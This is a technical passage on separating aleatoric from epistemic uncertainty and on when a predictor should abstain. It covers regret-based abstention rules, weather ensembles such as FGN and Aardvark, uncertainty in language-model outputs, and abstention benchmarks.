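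Now let the ensemble stand in for the set of plausible truths, with all M members equally likely to be right. If member m is right, the target has mean μₘ and variance σₘ². Under squared error, the ensemble's prediction μ̄ then loses σₘ² + (μ̄ − μₘ)² on average, while someone who knows that member m is right predicts μₘ and loses σₘ². The noise σₘ² cancels, leaving (μ̄ − μₘ)². Averaging over the members gives

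E(x) = (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

which is the between-member variance.

Under logarithmic loss, the ensemble predicts the averaged probabilities p̄. If member m is right, this forecast loses −Σ pₘₖ log p̄ₖ on average, where the sum runs over the classes k, and the best forecast loses the entropy of pₘ. The average of the first quantity over the members is the entropy of p̄, so

E(x) = H(p̄) − average of H(pₘ)

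which is the mutual information.

If only the predicted label matters, the expected regret is the average of the members' largest probabilities minus the largest probability in their averaged prediction. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and one gives flu a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.9. The mutual information is 0.06 nats, but the regret is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 because both members lead to the same diagnosis. The company should use the loss that matches its decision to measure disagreement between members, or it will abstain over differences that couldn't change the decision.

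Franc and Paplham offer these derivations as a justification for mutual information, which Wimmer and colleagues had criticized as a measure of ignorance. The two positions are compatible, because mutual information can be the right quantity for deciding when to abstain under logarithmic loss without measuring ignorance in general. The derivations also assume that one member is right, so the regret rule can't detect an error that all members share.

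### A noisy target with plentiful data

Franc and Paplham illustrate the rules with inputs x drawn from a standard normal distribution, so about 95% of them lie between −2 and 2. The target has a mean of 0.5x + 1 and a noise variance of

v(x) = 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)²

The noise is smallest at x = −8, where inputs almost never occur. At x = 0, in the middle of the data, the noise variance is 2.66.

With a penalty of 1 for abstaining, a model following Chow's rule answers only if 0.04(x + 8)² is at most 0.9, or x is between about −12.7 and −3.3. Only about 1 input in 1,800 falls in that range, so a predictor using the exact true distribution would abstain on almost every input.

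For the Bayesian rule, Franc and Paplham train the model on ten examples and raise the penalty for abstaining to 2. The noise variance alone exceeds 2 for every x above −1.1, so the model can answer at most 13% of inputs. Uncertainty about the fitted line reduces that share further.

The regret rule with a cost of 1 depends on how well ten examples determine the line. For a rough calculation, suppose the ten inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the noise variance is 2.66 at each one, and the model starts with little prior information. The variance of the fitted line at x is then 2.66 × (1 + x²)/10.

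| Input x | Noise variance | Approximate expected regret | Chow's rule, cost 1 | Regret rule, cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.10 | 17.3 | answer | abstain |
| −3.3 | 0.98 | 3.2 | answer | abstain |
| 0 | 2.66 | 0.27 | abstain | answer |
| 1.5 | 3.71 | 0.86 | abstain | answer |
| 3 | 4.94 | 2.7 | abstain | abstain |

Under this approximation, the model answers for x between about −1.7 and 1.7, which covers 90% of inputs. Its average error there is large, but the ideal predictor's is almost as large.

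Franc and Paplham also simulated cubic curves with the same noise, repeating the experiment 3,000 times and varying the number of training examples. They measured the average regret on the answered inputs across all possible cutoffs. The regret rule had the lowest regret at every training set size. With few examples, the Bayesian rule did nearly as well, because uncertainty about the curve made up most of the total uncertainty. With more examples, noise made up most of it, and the Bayesian rule came to behave like a rule based on noise alone.

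The simulation's setup favours the regret rule, because the score is the quantity the rule minimizes. The model was also given the true noise variance and the right type of curve, and the bus company knows neither. Franc and Paplham leave tests on real tasks to future work.

### What abstaining costs

A cost of 1 doesn't mean the same thing in Chow's rule and the regret rule. Write A for the noise term, so that T = A + E. The condition for answering under the regret rule, E ≤ δ, is the same as

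A + E ≤ A + δ

So the regret rule is the Bayesian rule with an abstention cost of A + δ, which is higher for noisier inputs. Chow's rule allows such a cost, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost c that depends on the input.

A cost of A + δ makes sense if the person who takes over can learn the true distribution but not the outcome. For example, the company might pay a surveyor δ to time many trips on a route. It would then know the mean, but red lights would still make trips vary, so it would still incur the loss A. A fixed cost makes sense if the fallback reveals the outcome, as when a laboratory test shows whether a patient has a cold or flu.

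Many fallbacks are somewhere in between. If the fallback removes a share f of the noise, abstaining costs δ + (1 − f)A, and the model should answer if

f × A + E ≤ δ

Suppose δ is 5. The ensemble estimates noise of 8.98 and disagreement of 0.02 for route A, and 1 and 8 for route B. If abstaining resolves none of the noise, the left-hand side is 0.02 for A and 8 for B, so the company should answer for A and abstain for B. If a dispatcher with live traffic cameras can remove two-thirds of the noise, the left-hand side becomes 6.0 for A and 8.7 for B, so the company should leave both routes to the dispatcher.

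This formula assumes that the fallback resolves all the epistemic uncertainty. A second model trained on the same thirty night trips wouldn't, so abstaining and using that model instead would gain little.

### The weighted-sum theorem

Paplhám and colleagues arrive at the same family of rules without assuming a cost. They set two limits, one on the average loss of the answered inputs and one on their average regret, and ask which rule answers the most inputs within both. They prove that the best rule is to answer if

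(1 − w) × A(x) + w × E(x) ≤ τ

for some cutoff τ and some weight w between 1/2 and 1. Here A and E are the true aleatoric and epistemic terms, with E being the actual regret of the model's prediction. At w = 1/2, both terms count equally and the rule is a cutoff on total expected loss. At w = 1, only regret counts.

The proof attaches a price to each limit. Let ν₁ be the price of a unit of expected loss and ν₂ the price of a unit of regret, and let each answered input earn a reward of 1. Since the expected loss is A + E, answering costs

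ν₁ × (A + E) + ν₂ × E = ν₁ × A + (ν₁ + ν₂) × E

and the model should answer if this is below 1. Dividing by 2ν₁ + ν₂ makes the two weights add up to 1 and gives w = (ν₁ + ν₂)/(2ν₁ + ν₂). With both prices at 0.1, answering costs 0.90 for route A and 1.70 for route B, so the model answers only for A. The weight w is then 2/3.

The weight w is at least 1/2, because a limit on expected loss penalizes regret and noise equally, and a limit on regret only adds to the penalty on regret. Dividing the rule by w shows that (1 − w)/w plays the same role as the share f. A weight of 1/2 therefore corresponds to a fallback that resolves all the noise, and a weight of 1 to one that resolves none.

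The theorem requires finite average loss and regret, and a score that rarely takes exactly the same value at many inputs. The second condition fails if the loss depends only on the predicted label, because the regret is then zero wherever the model picks the right label. The best rule may then have to answer a random fraction of the tied inputs.

The theorem's main practical limitation is that it uses the true aleatoric and epistemic terms. In the regret benchmark, a weighted combination of estimates from current methods did little better than a single estimate. If an ensemble separates the two terms badly, no choice of weight will make it follow the optimal rule.

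### When to abstain on pure noise

Under the cost formula, noise is a reason to abstain only if someone can resolve part of it, either by waiting until the outcome is clearer or by obtaining inputs that the model doesn't have. Ruggieri and Pugnana give the example of a medical expert who has the results of additional tests. Errors also have to be serious enough to justify resolving the noise.

If the app can display only "10 minutes", a passenger can't tell route A from a route on which every trip takes 10 minutes. If it shows a dash instead, she at least knows not to rely on a 10-minute trip. If it shows the interval from 4 to 16 minutes, she knows this and also that a 25-minute trip is unlikely.

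Without these conditions, a model that applies Chow's rule to full forecasts can withhold a forecast that nobody can improve. For example, a 50% forecast for a fair coin has a logarithmic loss of 0.693 nats, so the model would abstain if the penalty for abstaining were below that.

*Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time series Forecasting* (Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where it is reasonable to abstain because of noise. Its models predict a single value for each of several future time steps, and the user chooses what share of the steps to forecast on average. Under squared error, the best rule that accepts or rejects a whole forecast adds up the variances of its steps and rejects the forecast if the sum is too large. After a rejection, the user can defer the decision to a person or collect more information.

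A model can also forecast only part of the period. Stradiotti and colleagues derive a rule that ends the forecast where the sum of the variances, minus a fixed allowance for each step, is lowest. With variances of 1, 2, 4 and 9 and an allowance of 5, the running totals are −4, −7, −8 and −4, so the model forecasts three steps and drops the fourth. Their example is an athlete whose next few seasons are easier to predict than the end of their career. A more flexible version can skip the start, as when traffic is unpredictable just after a crash but should be normal an hour later.

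The methods outperformed several baselines on 24 datasets. However, the variances come from a single network trained with the β-weighted loss, so they include the network's own errors as well as the noise. They therefore don't distinguish a step that nobody could predict from one that more data would help predict. Even for the athlete's late career, a wide range would be more useful than no answer to a team that has to offer a long contract today.

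### Models that can return a set or abstain

Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019), in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, make the opposing case. They train models that return a prediction set for some inputs and abstain for others, and noise alone can be enough to make the models abstain. For intervals that should miss with probability α, the loss is

α × (half the interval's length) + (distance by which the target falls outside)

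which is the interval score from earlier on a different scale. Abstaining costs δ. To discourage answers where data are scarce, they add a penalty η for the share of the input space on which the model answers. With unlimited data, the best model answers if

expected loss of the best interval < δ − η / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of the training inputs at x. Where inputs are common, the penalty hardly matters and the rule is a limit on the interval's expected loss. With δ = 0.23 and η = 0.01, the limit is 0.13 at a density of 0.1. At a density of 0.04 it is below zero, so the model always abstains.

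Feng and colleagues applied this to intensive care patients, predicting length of stay from measurements taken in the first 48 hours. The models produced 80% intervals for the logarithm of the stay in hours, and the penalty for abstaining was 0.23. If the logarithm is normally distributed and the density penalty is negligible, the model abstains when the upper end of the best interval is more than about five times the lower end. It would abstain when the best interval was 2 to 11 days, even if the ensemble had estimated that interval perfectly.

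The study trained its models on patients aged 40 or under and tested them on both younger and older patients. The selective model returned intervals for 59% of the younger group and 63% of the older group. A simpler model that abstained only when its interval was too long returned intervals for about 90% of each group. The selective model had a lower average loss, 0.242 compared with 0.263 for younger patients and 0.230 compared with 0.250 for older ones. But the study assigned a loss of 0.23 to each abstention, so neither model did better on average than abstaining for every patient would have.

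The weak point in the case for abstaining is that the user may still need an estimate. The model abstains when even the best interval has a high expected loss, but by definition no other interval based on the same measurements has a lower one. A hospital planner who gets no interval still has to assume something about how long the patient will stay. With no interval for about two patients in five, the planner would have to fill the gaps with guesses that are worse on average than the intervals the model withheld.

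When predicting a patient's length of stay, a wide interval is a good output for someone who has to plan today's beds. Abstaining is more sensible for a doctor who can wait a day, since another day of measurements may explain much of what looked like noise.

The choice matters less when the set would contain every possible answer. Feng and colleagues also predicted whether patients would die in hospital, and set the penalty for abstaining at 0.5 nats, the entropy of an 80–20 split. A patient with a 70% chance of survival has a higher entropy, 0.61 nats, so the model abstains. A 90% prediction set for this patient would contain both "survives" and "dies", so withholding it loses less information than withholding the 70% estimate.

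The same reasoning limits when a model should abstain because of epistemic uncertainty. If nobody can ride the new bus route, route B, or consult someone who knows it, the wide interval is still the company's best summary. Disagreement among ensemble members is a better reason to abstain than noise because more records of the same kind can resolve it without new inputs.

### Inputs far from the training data

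All these rules rely on the within-member and between-member variances, and both can be wrong for an input unlike anything in the training data. Training didn't fit the members' predicted variances to outcomes for such inputs, so the within-member variance depends on how the networks extrapolate. The members may also extrapolate alike, which makes the between-member variance small. Conformal calibration doesn't fix this, because it sets the threshold using inputs similar to the training data.

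Feng and colleagues demonstrated the failure by training networks on the handwritten digits 0 to 8 and having them abstain when the prediction's entropy exceeded 0.3 nats. The table shows the percentage of images that five-network ensembles answered. The last row gives the result for the selective method with its penalty for answering where data are scarce.

| Ensemble of five | Digits 0–8 | Digit 9 | Clothing | Random noise |
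|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy cutoff | 87.4 | 14.7 | 15.4 | 27.4 |
| Entropy cutoff and outlier detector | 87.0 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Selective method | 87.0 | 13.3 | 5.1 | 0.1 |

With the entropy cutoff alone, the ensemble confidently assigned a digit to more than a quarter of the images of random noise. Since the aleatoric and epistemic terms add up to the total entropy, both were below 0.3 nats for those images, and no reweighting of the terms with a similar cutoff would have flagged them. A single network did worse, assigning a digit to 62% of the noise images.

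The outlier detector uses only the input, not the prediction, and it rejected all the random noise. It made no difference for the digit 9, because images of 9 look too much like the training images. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe several such checks under the name *novelty rejection*. One kind estimates how common an input is in the training data and rejects rare inputs. Another trains a network to reconstruct its inputs and rejects any that it reconstructs badly. They cite a health-care model that used an outlier score to avoid predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

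An input check shouldn't replace the between-member term, because an unfamiliar input isn't always hard to predict. In the mortality task, when an outlier detector was added to the entropy cutoff, the share of patients over 40 who received a prediction fell from 97% to 74%. The selective method made predictions for 97% of these patients with a lower average loss, 0.47 compared with 0.81.

Paplhám and colleagues show how little the criteria overlap, using a synthetic problem in which they know every quantity exactly. The curve oscillates rapidly on the left, training data are scarce around the middle, and noise is high on the right. They rejected the worst 20% of inputs separately by expected loss, by regret and by scarcity of training data. Of the inputs rejected for expected loss or scarcity, at most 1% were rejected for both. Of those rejected for regret or scarcity, at most 35% were rejected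 for both. The company therefore needs both an input check and a measure of disagreement.

Smaller changes in the inputs can go unnoticed and still reduce coverage and accuracy. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* combines prediction sets with referral to specialists. On images from the original source, the 90% sets contained the right diagnosis 90.4% of the time, and the system kept 32% of cases, with an accuracy of 97.9%. On a dataset from different devices, the average set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 labels and the system kept only 11.5% of cases. Both changes were in the right direction but too small to prevent coverage from falling to 84.2% and accuracy on the kept cases from falling to 93.0%. Labelled examples from the new devices would reveal the shortfall and allow recalibration.

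### A decision table

The company should first check whether the input resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the company should abstain or refer the case, whatever the values of the two terms. For the remaining inputs, the table gives a default action.

| | Low between-member variance | High between-member variance |
|---|---|---|
| **Low within-member variance** | Return a narrow set or a single value. | Abstain and collect more data or consult someone who knows the case. If neither is possible, return a wide set and state that more data could narrow it. |
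| **High within-member variance** | Return a wide set. Abstain only if the output must be a single value, errors are costly, and someone can wait or obtain further inputs. | Collect data first, then estimate both terms again. If an answer is needed now, return a wide set and state that the noise estimate is unreliable. |

Between-member variance is "high" if it exceeds δ. If the company would rather show a dash than a mean that is typically off by more than 2 minutes, δ is 2² = 4. Route A's variance of 0.02 is well below that, and route B's variance of 8 is above it. An estimate from five members is too imprecise to classify routes near the cutoff, so the company should use more members if many routes fall there.

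Within-member variance has no similar cutoff, because a large value is a reason to widen the set rather than withhold it. It justifies abstaining only when a fallback can remove enough of the noise to be worth using.

When the within-member variance and the variance between the members' means are both high, the within-member variance is less trustworthy because it also counts errors in the means as noise. More data would bring the means closer together and lower both variances, so an input that seemed to need a wide set might need a narrower one.

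## Two applications: weather forecasts and language models

Traditional forecasting centres run a physics simulation of the atmosphere many times, with slightly different starting conditions, and publish the range of results. Machine-learning weather models now produce such ranges too, and some of them have separate sources of variation for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Language models' outputs also vary, but this variation is harder to interpret because many questions have more than one good answer.

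### How FGN produces a range of forecasts

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN (functional generative network), a weather model from Google DeepMind. FGN starts from two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one. It then uses this prediction as an input and repeats the step until the forecast reaches 15 days ahead.

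For epistemic uncertainty, FGN uses a deep ensemble of four networks with about 180 million weights each, trained separately from different random starting weights. For aleatoric uncertainty, each network receives 32 random numbers at every step, which slightly change how it processes the weather. In effect, the network's weights become

θ = θ* + Δε

where θ* is the central set of weights, ε is the random numbers, and Δ determines how they alter the weights. Training sets both θ* and Δ. The 32 numbers stand in for everything that affects the weather but is missing from the inputs.

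Each 15-day forecast uses the same network throughout but draws new random numbers at each of its 60 steps. This suits the two kinds of uncertainty, because a mistake in what a network has learned recurs at every step, while chance variation is new each time. Each network produces 14 forecasts, for a total of 56.

Grouping the 56 forecasts by network gives the within-member and between-member variances. The between-member variance needs a correction for having only 14 draws per network, and it will still be very imprecise because there are only four networks.

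The spread between networks also depends on which ones the researchers keep. During validation, Alet and colleagues found that one training seed led to unstable forecasts, so they discarded that network and trained a replacement. This is sensible for a product, but it means the four networks are not a random sample of what the training procedure can produce.

### The score that FGN minimizes

FGN's networks don't output a variance. They learn the right amount of spread from the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, which compares forecasts drawn from the model with what happened. In training, each network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of an outcome y, and the score is

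½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The score is zero if the outcome lies between the two forecasts. Otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer forecast. Lower scores are better. The score still penalises a very wide distribution, because two draws from it often land on the same side of the outcome and far away from it.

Suppose the temperature in a town, given the inputs, is normally distributed around 20 °C with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. A model that always forecasts exactly 20 has an average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 2.39, where lower is better. A model that forecasts the true distribution scores 1.69, and one that forecasts a normal distribution with the right mean but twice the standard deviation scores 1.97. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, so no forecast has a better average score than the true distribution.

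The training loss averages this score over every location and weather variable separately, so it doesn't directly reward realistic maps. Separate models for each town could score well even if they forecast a storm in one town and calm weather in the next. Such inconsistency would matter when forecasting total rainfall over a river basin, because the variance of a total depends on whether its parts rise and fall together.

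FGN nevertheless produces coherent maps. Alet and colleagues think this is because the same 32 random numbers generate all 87 million outputs of a step, which makes it hard for neighbouring places to vary independently. They also suspect that 32 may be slightly too few, since some humidity forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns.

### Skill and calibration

Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast, DeepMind's previous model, on weather from 2023. GenCast had already outperformed the leading physics-based ensemble. FGN had a better CRPS for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is), with an average improvement of 6.5%. Its average forecasts of cyclone tracks were about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's were two days ahead.

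Weather researchers check calibration with the *spread–skill ratio*, roughly the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by the typical error of their average. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident. FGN's ratio was close to 1 at all lead times. However, the ratio tests only the total variance, not how it is split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

The gain from the four-network ensemble is also hard to isolate. A stripped-down FGN with a single network of GenCast's size beat GenCast by 2.7% on average, and training it on sequences of several steps raised the margin to 4%. The full version added larger networks, shorter time steps and the ensemble, and any of these could account for the rest of the 6.5%.

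### How much comes from the model and how much from the weather

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Bayesian Deep Learning and Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, tried to measure the two contributions by switching each one off. They learned a mean and a standard deviation for every weight in one network, then sampled six versions of it instead of training several networks. They ran each version on eight altered copies of the weather, producing 48 forecasts.

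The method multiplies the change since the previous step by a random factor, so the alterations are larger where the weather is changing quickly and zero where nothing has changed. If the temperature has risen from 10 to 14 °C and the factor is 1.1, the rise becomes 4.4 degrees and the altered temperature is 14.4 °C. Xiong and colleagues treat the variation from these alterations as aleatoric and the variation between versions of the network as epistemic.

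The table gives the spread–skill ratios with one source of variation and with both.

| Variable | Days ahead | Network versions only | Altered weather only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the 500 hPa pressure level | 1 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| | 10 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Eastward wind near the ground | 1 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| | 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Temperature near the ground | 1 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
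| | 10 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that aleatoric uncertainty contributes most in the short range and epistemic uncertainty in the long range. The figures for wind and pressure fit this pattern, but those for temperature don't, because after one day the network versions already produce more spread than the altered weather does.

The table also shows why the shares are hard to define at long range. Variances from independent sources should add, and so should the squared ratios if the forecast errors are similar in all three versions. For temperature one day ahead, 0.46² + 0.27² is 0.28, close to the 0.29 for both sources together. Ten days ahead, the sum is 1.45, but the figure for both sources together is 0.98.

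The likely reason is chaos, which makes small differences between forecasts grow until the forecasts differ almost as much as the weather on randomly chosen days of the same season. Either source of variation alone can produce most of that spread, so adding the other increases it only a little. The share assigned to each source therefore depends on which one is credited with the spread that either could produce.

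### A nested ensemble built on raw observations

In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) measured the shares of the two kinds of uncertainty in a modified version of Aardvark Weather, a model that works from raw observations. Its encoder turns readings from satellites, ships, balloons and ground stations into a map of the atmosphere, and its processor moves that map forward one day at a time. They added random noise to the encoder to represent uncertainty left by the observations. To represent uncertainty about the model, they used *dropout* in the processor, which randomly switches off 5% of the network's units.

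Seven draws of the encoder noise, each followed by seven runs with different dropout, give 49 forecasts in seven groups. Almeida and colleagues interpret the variance between the group averages, which comes from the observations, as aleatoric, and the variance within the groups, which comes from dropout, as epistemic. This is the reverse of a deep ensemble, where the variance between groups is epistemic because each group comes from a different network.

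Dropout accounted for 87% of the variance one day ahead and 96% ten days ahead. Almeida and colleagues warn that these shares are upper bounds on the model's contribution. One cause they found is that dropout can compensate for uncertainty in the observations. When they prevented this by retraining the processor on maps without encoder noise, the observations' share one day ahead was 25%, compared with 14% in a similar system without that change. From day five, the shares in the two systems were nearly equal.

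The formula also gives any overlap to dropout. Suppose that after ten days, chaos has made the seven forecasts in each group almost unrelated. The group averages will then be similar, so the observations' share will be close to zero, even if encoder noise alone could have produced nearly all the spread. Grouping the forecasts by dropout pattern would give the overlap to the observations instead. Almeida and colleagues propose an experiment that would measure the overlap separately.

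It is also doubtful that dropout measures epistemic uncertainty here. FGN keeps one network for a whole forecast, but this system draws a new dropout pattern every day, so its supposed model error behaves more like fresh noise. Almeida and colleagues also acknowledge that a fixed dropout rate can't adjust to the amount of training data, as an epistemic estimate should. The 96% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of ten-day uncertainty that a better model could remove.

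The evidence for the observation term is better. Almeida and colleagues withheld one type of observation at a time and reran the ensemble. When they withheld data from the most influential instrument, a satellite sounder called IASI, the variance attributed to observations rose by 66–84% over the first four days, while the dropout variance changed by up to about 10%. Withholding weather balloon readings, the least influential type, changed every term by only about 1%. The rise in the observation term was expected, because removing an input should raise aleatoric uncertainty.

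The total variance, though, changed by only −3% to +4% when the sounder was missing, because the observation term was a small part of it. If losing the sounder makes the forecasts much worse, the overall spread would barely reflect it. The observation term also looks too small before the forecast begins, when the spread was only 0.60 times the typical error.

These two experiments don't establish what fraction of weather uncertainty is epistemic, because the shares they estimate depend on how the researchers inject the randomness and assign the overlap. The shares are more useful for comparisons within one system, such as finding which instrument's loss would raise the observation term most.

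### Why forecasters publish the whole range

Someone deciding whether to prepare for a storm needs to know how likely it is. If preparing costs C and being caught unprepared costs L, preparing pays off when the probability of the storm exceeds C/L. A warehouse owner who can spend $1,000 to prevent $100,000 of damage should act on any probability above 1%, while a neighbour with costlier precautions may need a probability of at least 30%. When the probability is between those two thresholds, a forecast of just "storm" or "no storm" will mislead one of them.

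Almeida and colleagues measured the benefit of the ensemble with *relative economic value*, a scale on which 0 means no better than knowing the local climate and 1 means a perfect forecast. Ten days ahead, when forecasts are very uncertain, the ensemble had a maximum value of 0.32 for events in the highest and lowest tenth of the local range, compared with 0.07 for the original Aardvark model, which gives a single forecast. Part of the gain may come from better accuracy rather than from giving a range, because the error of the ensemble's average forecast was also 13.6% lower.

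Detecting rare outcomes requires many forecasts. Suppose a damaging storm has a 2% chance of reaching the warehouse. With 50 independent forecasts from a perfectly calibrated model, there is a 36% chance that none shows the storm, in which case the owner would wrongly decide not to prepare. With 1,000 forecasts, about 20 would show it.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its cyclone model, which is based on FGN, now produces 1,000 forecasts for each cyclone, up from 50 at a time in 2025. The model uses these forecasts to generate local maps of the probability of damaging winds. The additional forecasts are meant to capture rare events, such as a storm that strengthens very quickly.

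The US National Hurricane Center began using the model in 2025. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that, about three days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, the model gave forecasters unusually high confidence that the storm would intensify rapidly. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, found that the model's track and intensity guidance was the most accurate of the Atlantic season. The season's results are better evidence than a single storm, although Franklin also advised caution with a new tool. Freedman attributes the range of forecasts to slightly different starting conditions, which is how traditional ensembles work, but the published version of FGN varies the network.

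Forecasters still compare the model with others. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. In 2026, the centre added DeepMind's model to some of the tools it uses to combine several models' guidance. These models differ in much more than their random seeds, so comparing them can reveal errors that one model's own range misses.

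Waiting reduces the uncertainty about a hurricane because tomorrow's forecast will start from newer observations. The rule from the previous section could therefore justify abstaining today, but evacuations and repairs take time. Forecasters can publish a wide range now and a narrower one tomorrow, so each person can decide how long to wait.

### Varied answers from a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and writes by drawing from those probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Varied answers don't necessarily mean the model lacks knowledge. For example, a model that has learned thousands of first names should suggest different ones when people repeatedly ask for a name.

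*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts text that has one knowable continuation with text that has many valid ones. If a model is split evenly between two words after "The capital of Burkina Faso is" and also after "She opened the drawer and took out a", its entropy is 0.693 nats in both cases. Someone who knew the capital would have an entropy of zero, so the model's uncertainty about it is epistemic. Even a perfect model of English would be unsure what came out of the drawer, so at least some of that uncertainty is aleatoric.

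Nobody knows the true distribution of the next word, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a much larger model as a stand-in. If a small model was unsure and the large one was confident, they treated the word as knowable. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers whose only input was the small model's internal activations, to predict where the large model would be more confident. The probes were accurate, and those trained on one kind of text also worked on other kinds.

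This suggests that the small model's activations contain more information about the type of uncertainty than its output probabilities do. But the probes can only be as good as the stand-in. If neither model can give an obscure composer's year of birth, the method labels the year unknowable, even though someone could look it up in a library.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training labels. It puts a possible answer into the prompt and checks whether the model then repeats it. A model that doesn't know the capital should repeat the suggested answer, but it has less reason to repeat an object found in a drawer, because the contents of one drawer reveal little about what is in the next. Similarly, seeing one toss helps someone bet on the fixed coin but not on the fair one. The method did better than chance, but it relies on the model responding to hints in the expected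 way.

### Varying the model or varying the question

Repeated sampling from one model can also miss ignorance. Suppose we ask five language models for a composer's year of birth, ten times each. Each model gives the same year every time, but no two models give the same year. Anyone who sampled only one model would see no variation. The average entropy within the models is zero, and the mutual information is log 5, or 1.61 nats.

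Training several large language models from scratch is extremely expensive, so comparing existing models in this way is a cheap substitute for a deep ensemble. As with any ensemble of mixed members, shared errors or one poor model can make the comparison misleading.

The comparison also has to account for small samples and different wordings. If two models draw from the same long list of names, ten names from each may hardly overlap, so the researcher has to apply the correction for sampled outputs to the apparent disagreement. The researcher also has to group answers by meaning before calculating entropies, because "1874" and "He was born in 1874" are the same answer.

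In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead keep the model fixed and vary the question. They generate several clarified versions of the question, have the model answer each one, and combine the answers. Disagreement between the answers to different versions measures the question's ambiguity, which they treat as aleatoric uncertainty. They treat the average uncertainty that remains within each version as epistemic.

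For example, "Georgia" in "What is the capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the US state. If a model always answers "Tbilisi" to one clarified version and "Atlanta" to the other, and the two versions are weighted equally, the disagreement between versions is 0.693 nats and the remaining uncertainty is zero. If the question is clear but the model is split evenly between two answers, the figures are reversed.

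The variation between groups is aleatoric here, as in Almeida and colleagues' weather ensemble, because the groups come from different inputs. In an ensemble of models it is epistemic, so anyone who applies the formula has to check what differs between the groups before labelling its terms aleatoric or epistemic.

Clarification works best for questions that have one right answer once their meaning is clear. "Suggest a name for a baby girl" is already clear, so the answers vary within a single clarified version, and the method counts that variation as epistemic. The method can also miss an ambiguity if the model that writes the clarifications leaves out one of the readings.

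### Testing a model on dice and surveys

Dice allow a more direct test because the true distribution is known. If a model imitates a fair die 600 times in separate conversations, each face should appear about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 9. Asking the model to state the probability of each face is a different test from sampling its rolls, and a model could pass one and fail the other.

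For example, a model might correctly state that each face of a die has a probability of 1/6 but, when asked to roll it, answer "4" half the time and each other number 10% of the time. The stated forecast has no regret, but the distribution of the model's draws has a regret of 0.24 nats under logarithmic loss. A forecast should therefore use the stated probabilities, and simulated rolls should come from a random number generator.

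Survey questions work similarly if researchers know how a population answered. Suppose 60% of people answered "yes" and 40% "no". A model that imitates a random respondent should say "yes" 60% of the time. It will then match a randomly chosen person's answer 52% of the time, while a model that always says "yes" will match 60% of the time. Scoring by accuracy would therefore favour the model that never gives the answer 40% of people chose.

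### What abstention benchmarks reward

Benchmarks for abstention differ on how a model should respond to a question with several defensible answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 datasets, with questions that are underspecified, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. For an ambiguous question, it accepts a response that gives an answer for each reading. An April 2026 benchmark for models that handle both images and text instead counts several equally defensible answers as a reason to abstain.

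The argument for accepting an answer to each reading of an ambiguous question is that it works like a prediction set. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, "Tbilisi if you mean the country, Atlanta if you mean the state" contains everything the user needs, and a refusal would withhold it. The model has learned both capitals, so its epistemic uncertainty is low. Penalizing such answers would encourage developers to build models that leave out information they have learned.

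Abstaining is easier to justify when the system must commit to one answer. If someone asks a robot to fetch "the mug" and the camera shows two, a list of both mugs isn't enough for the robot to decide which one to pick up. Asking the person takes a few seconds and removes the ambiguity. This fits the earlier decision table, which allows abstaining because of noise in such cases.

A long list of interpretations can also be less useful than a clarifying question. An answer can name two capitals in one sentence, but a request to "fix the report" may have dozens of reasonable interpretations, and the user can usually say which one is right. If the user can't reply, the model should state its assumption or cover the most likely interpretations.

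Both benchmarks can be right for their own tasks, but a score that combines them would be hard to interpret. A model asked for the capital of Georgia could refuse to answer, ask which Georgia the user means, or give both capitals, and only the refusal doesn't help the user. A benchmark that records these responses separately would show whether a model abstains because it lacks knowledge or because the question has more than one answer.
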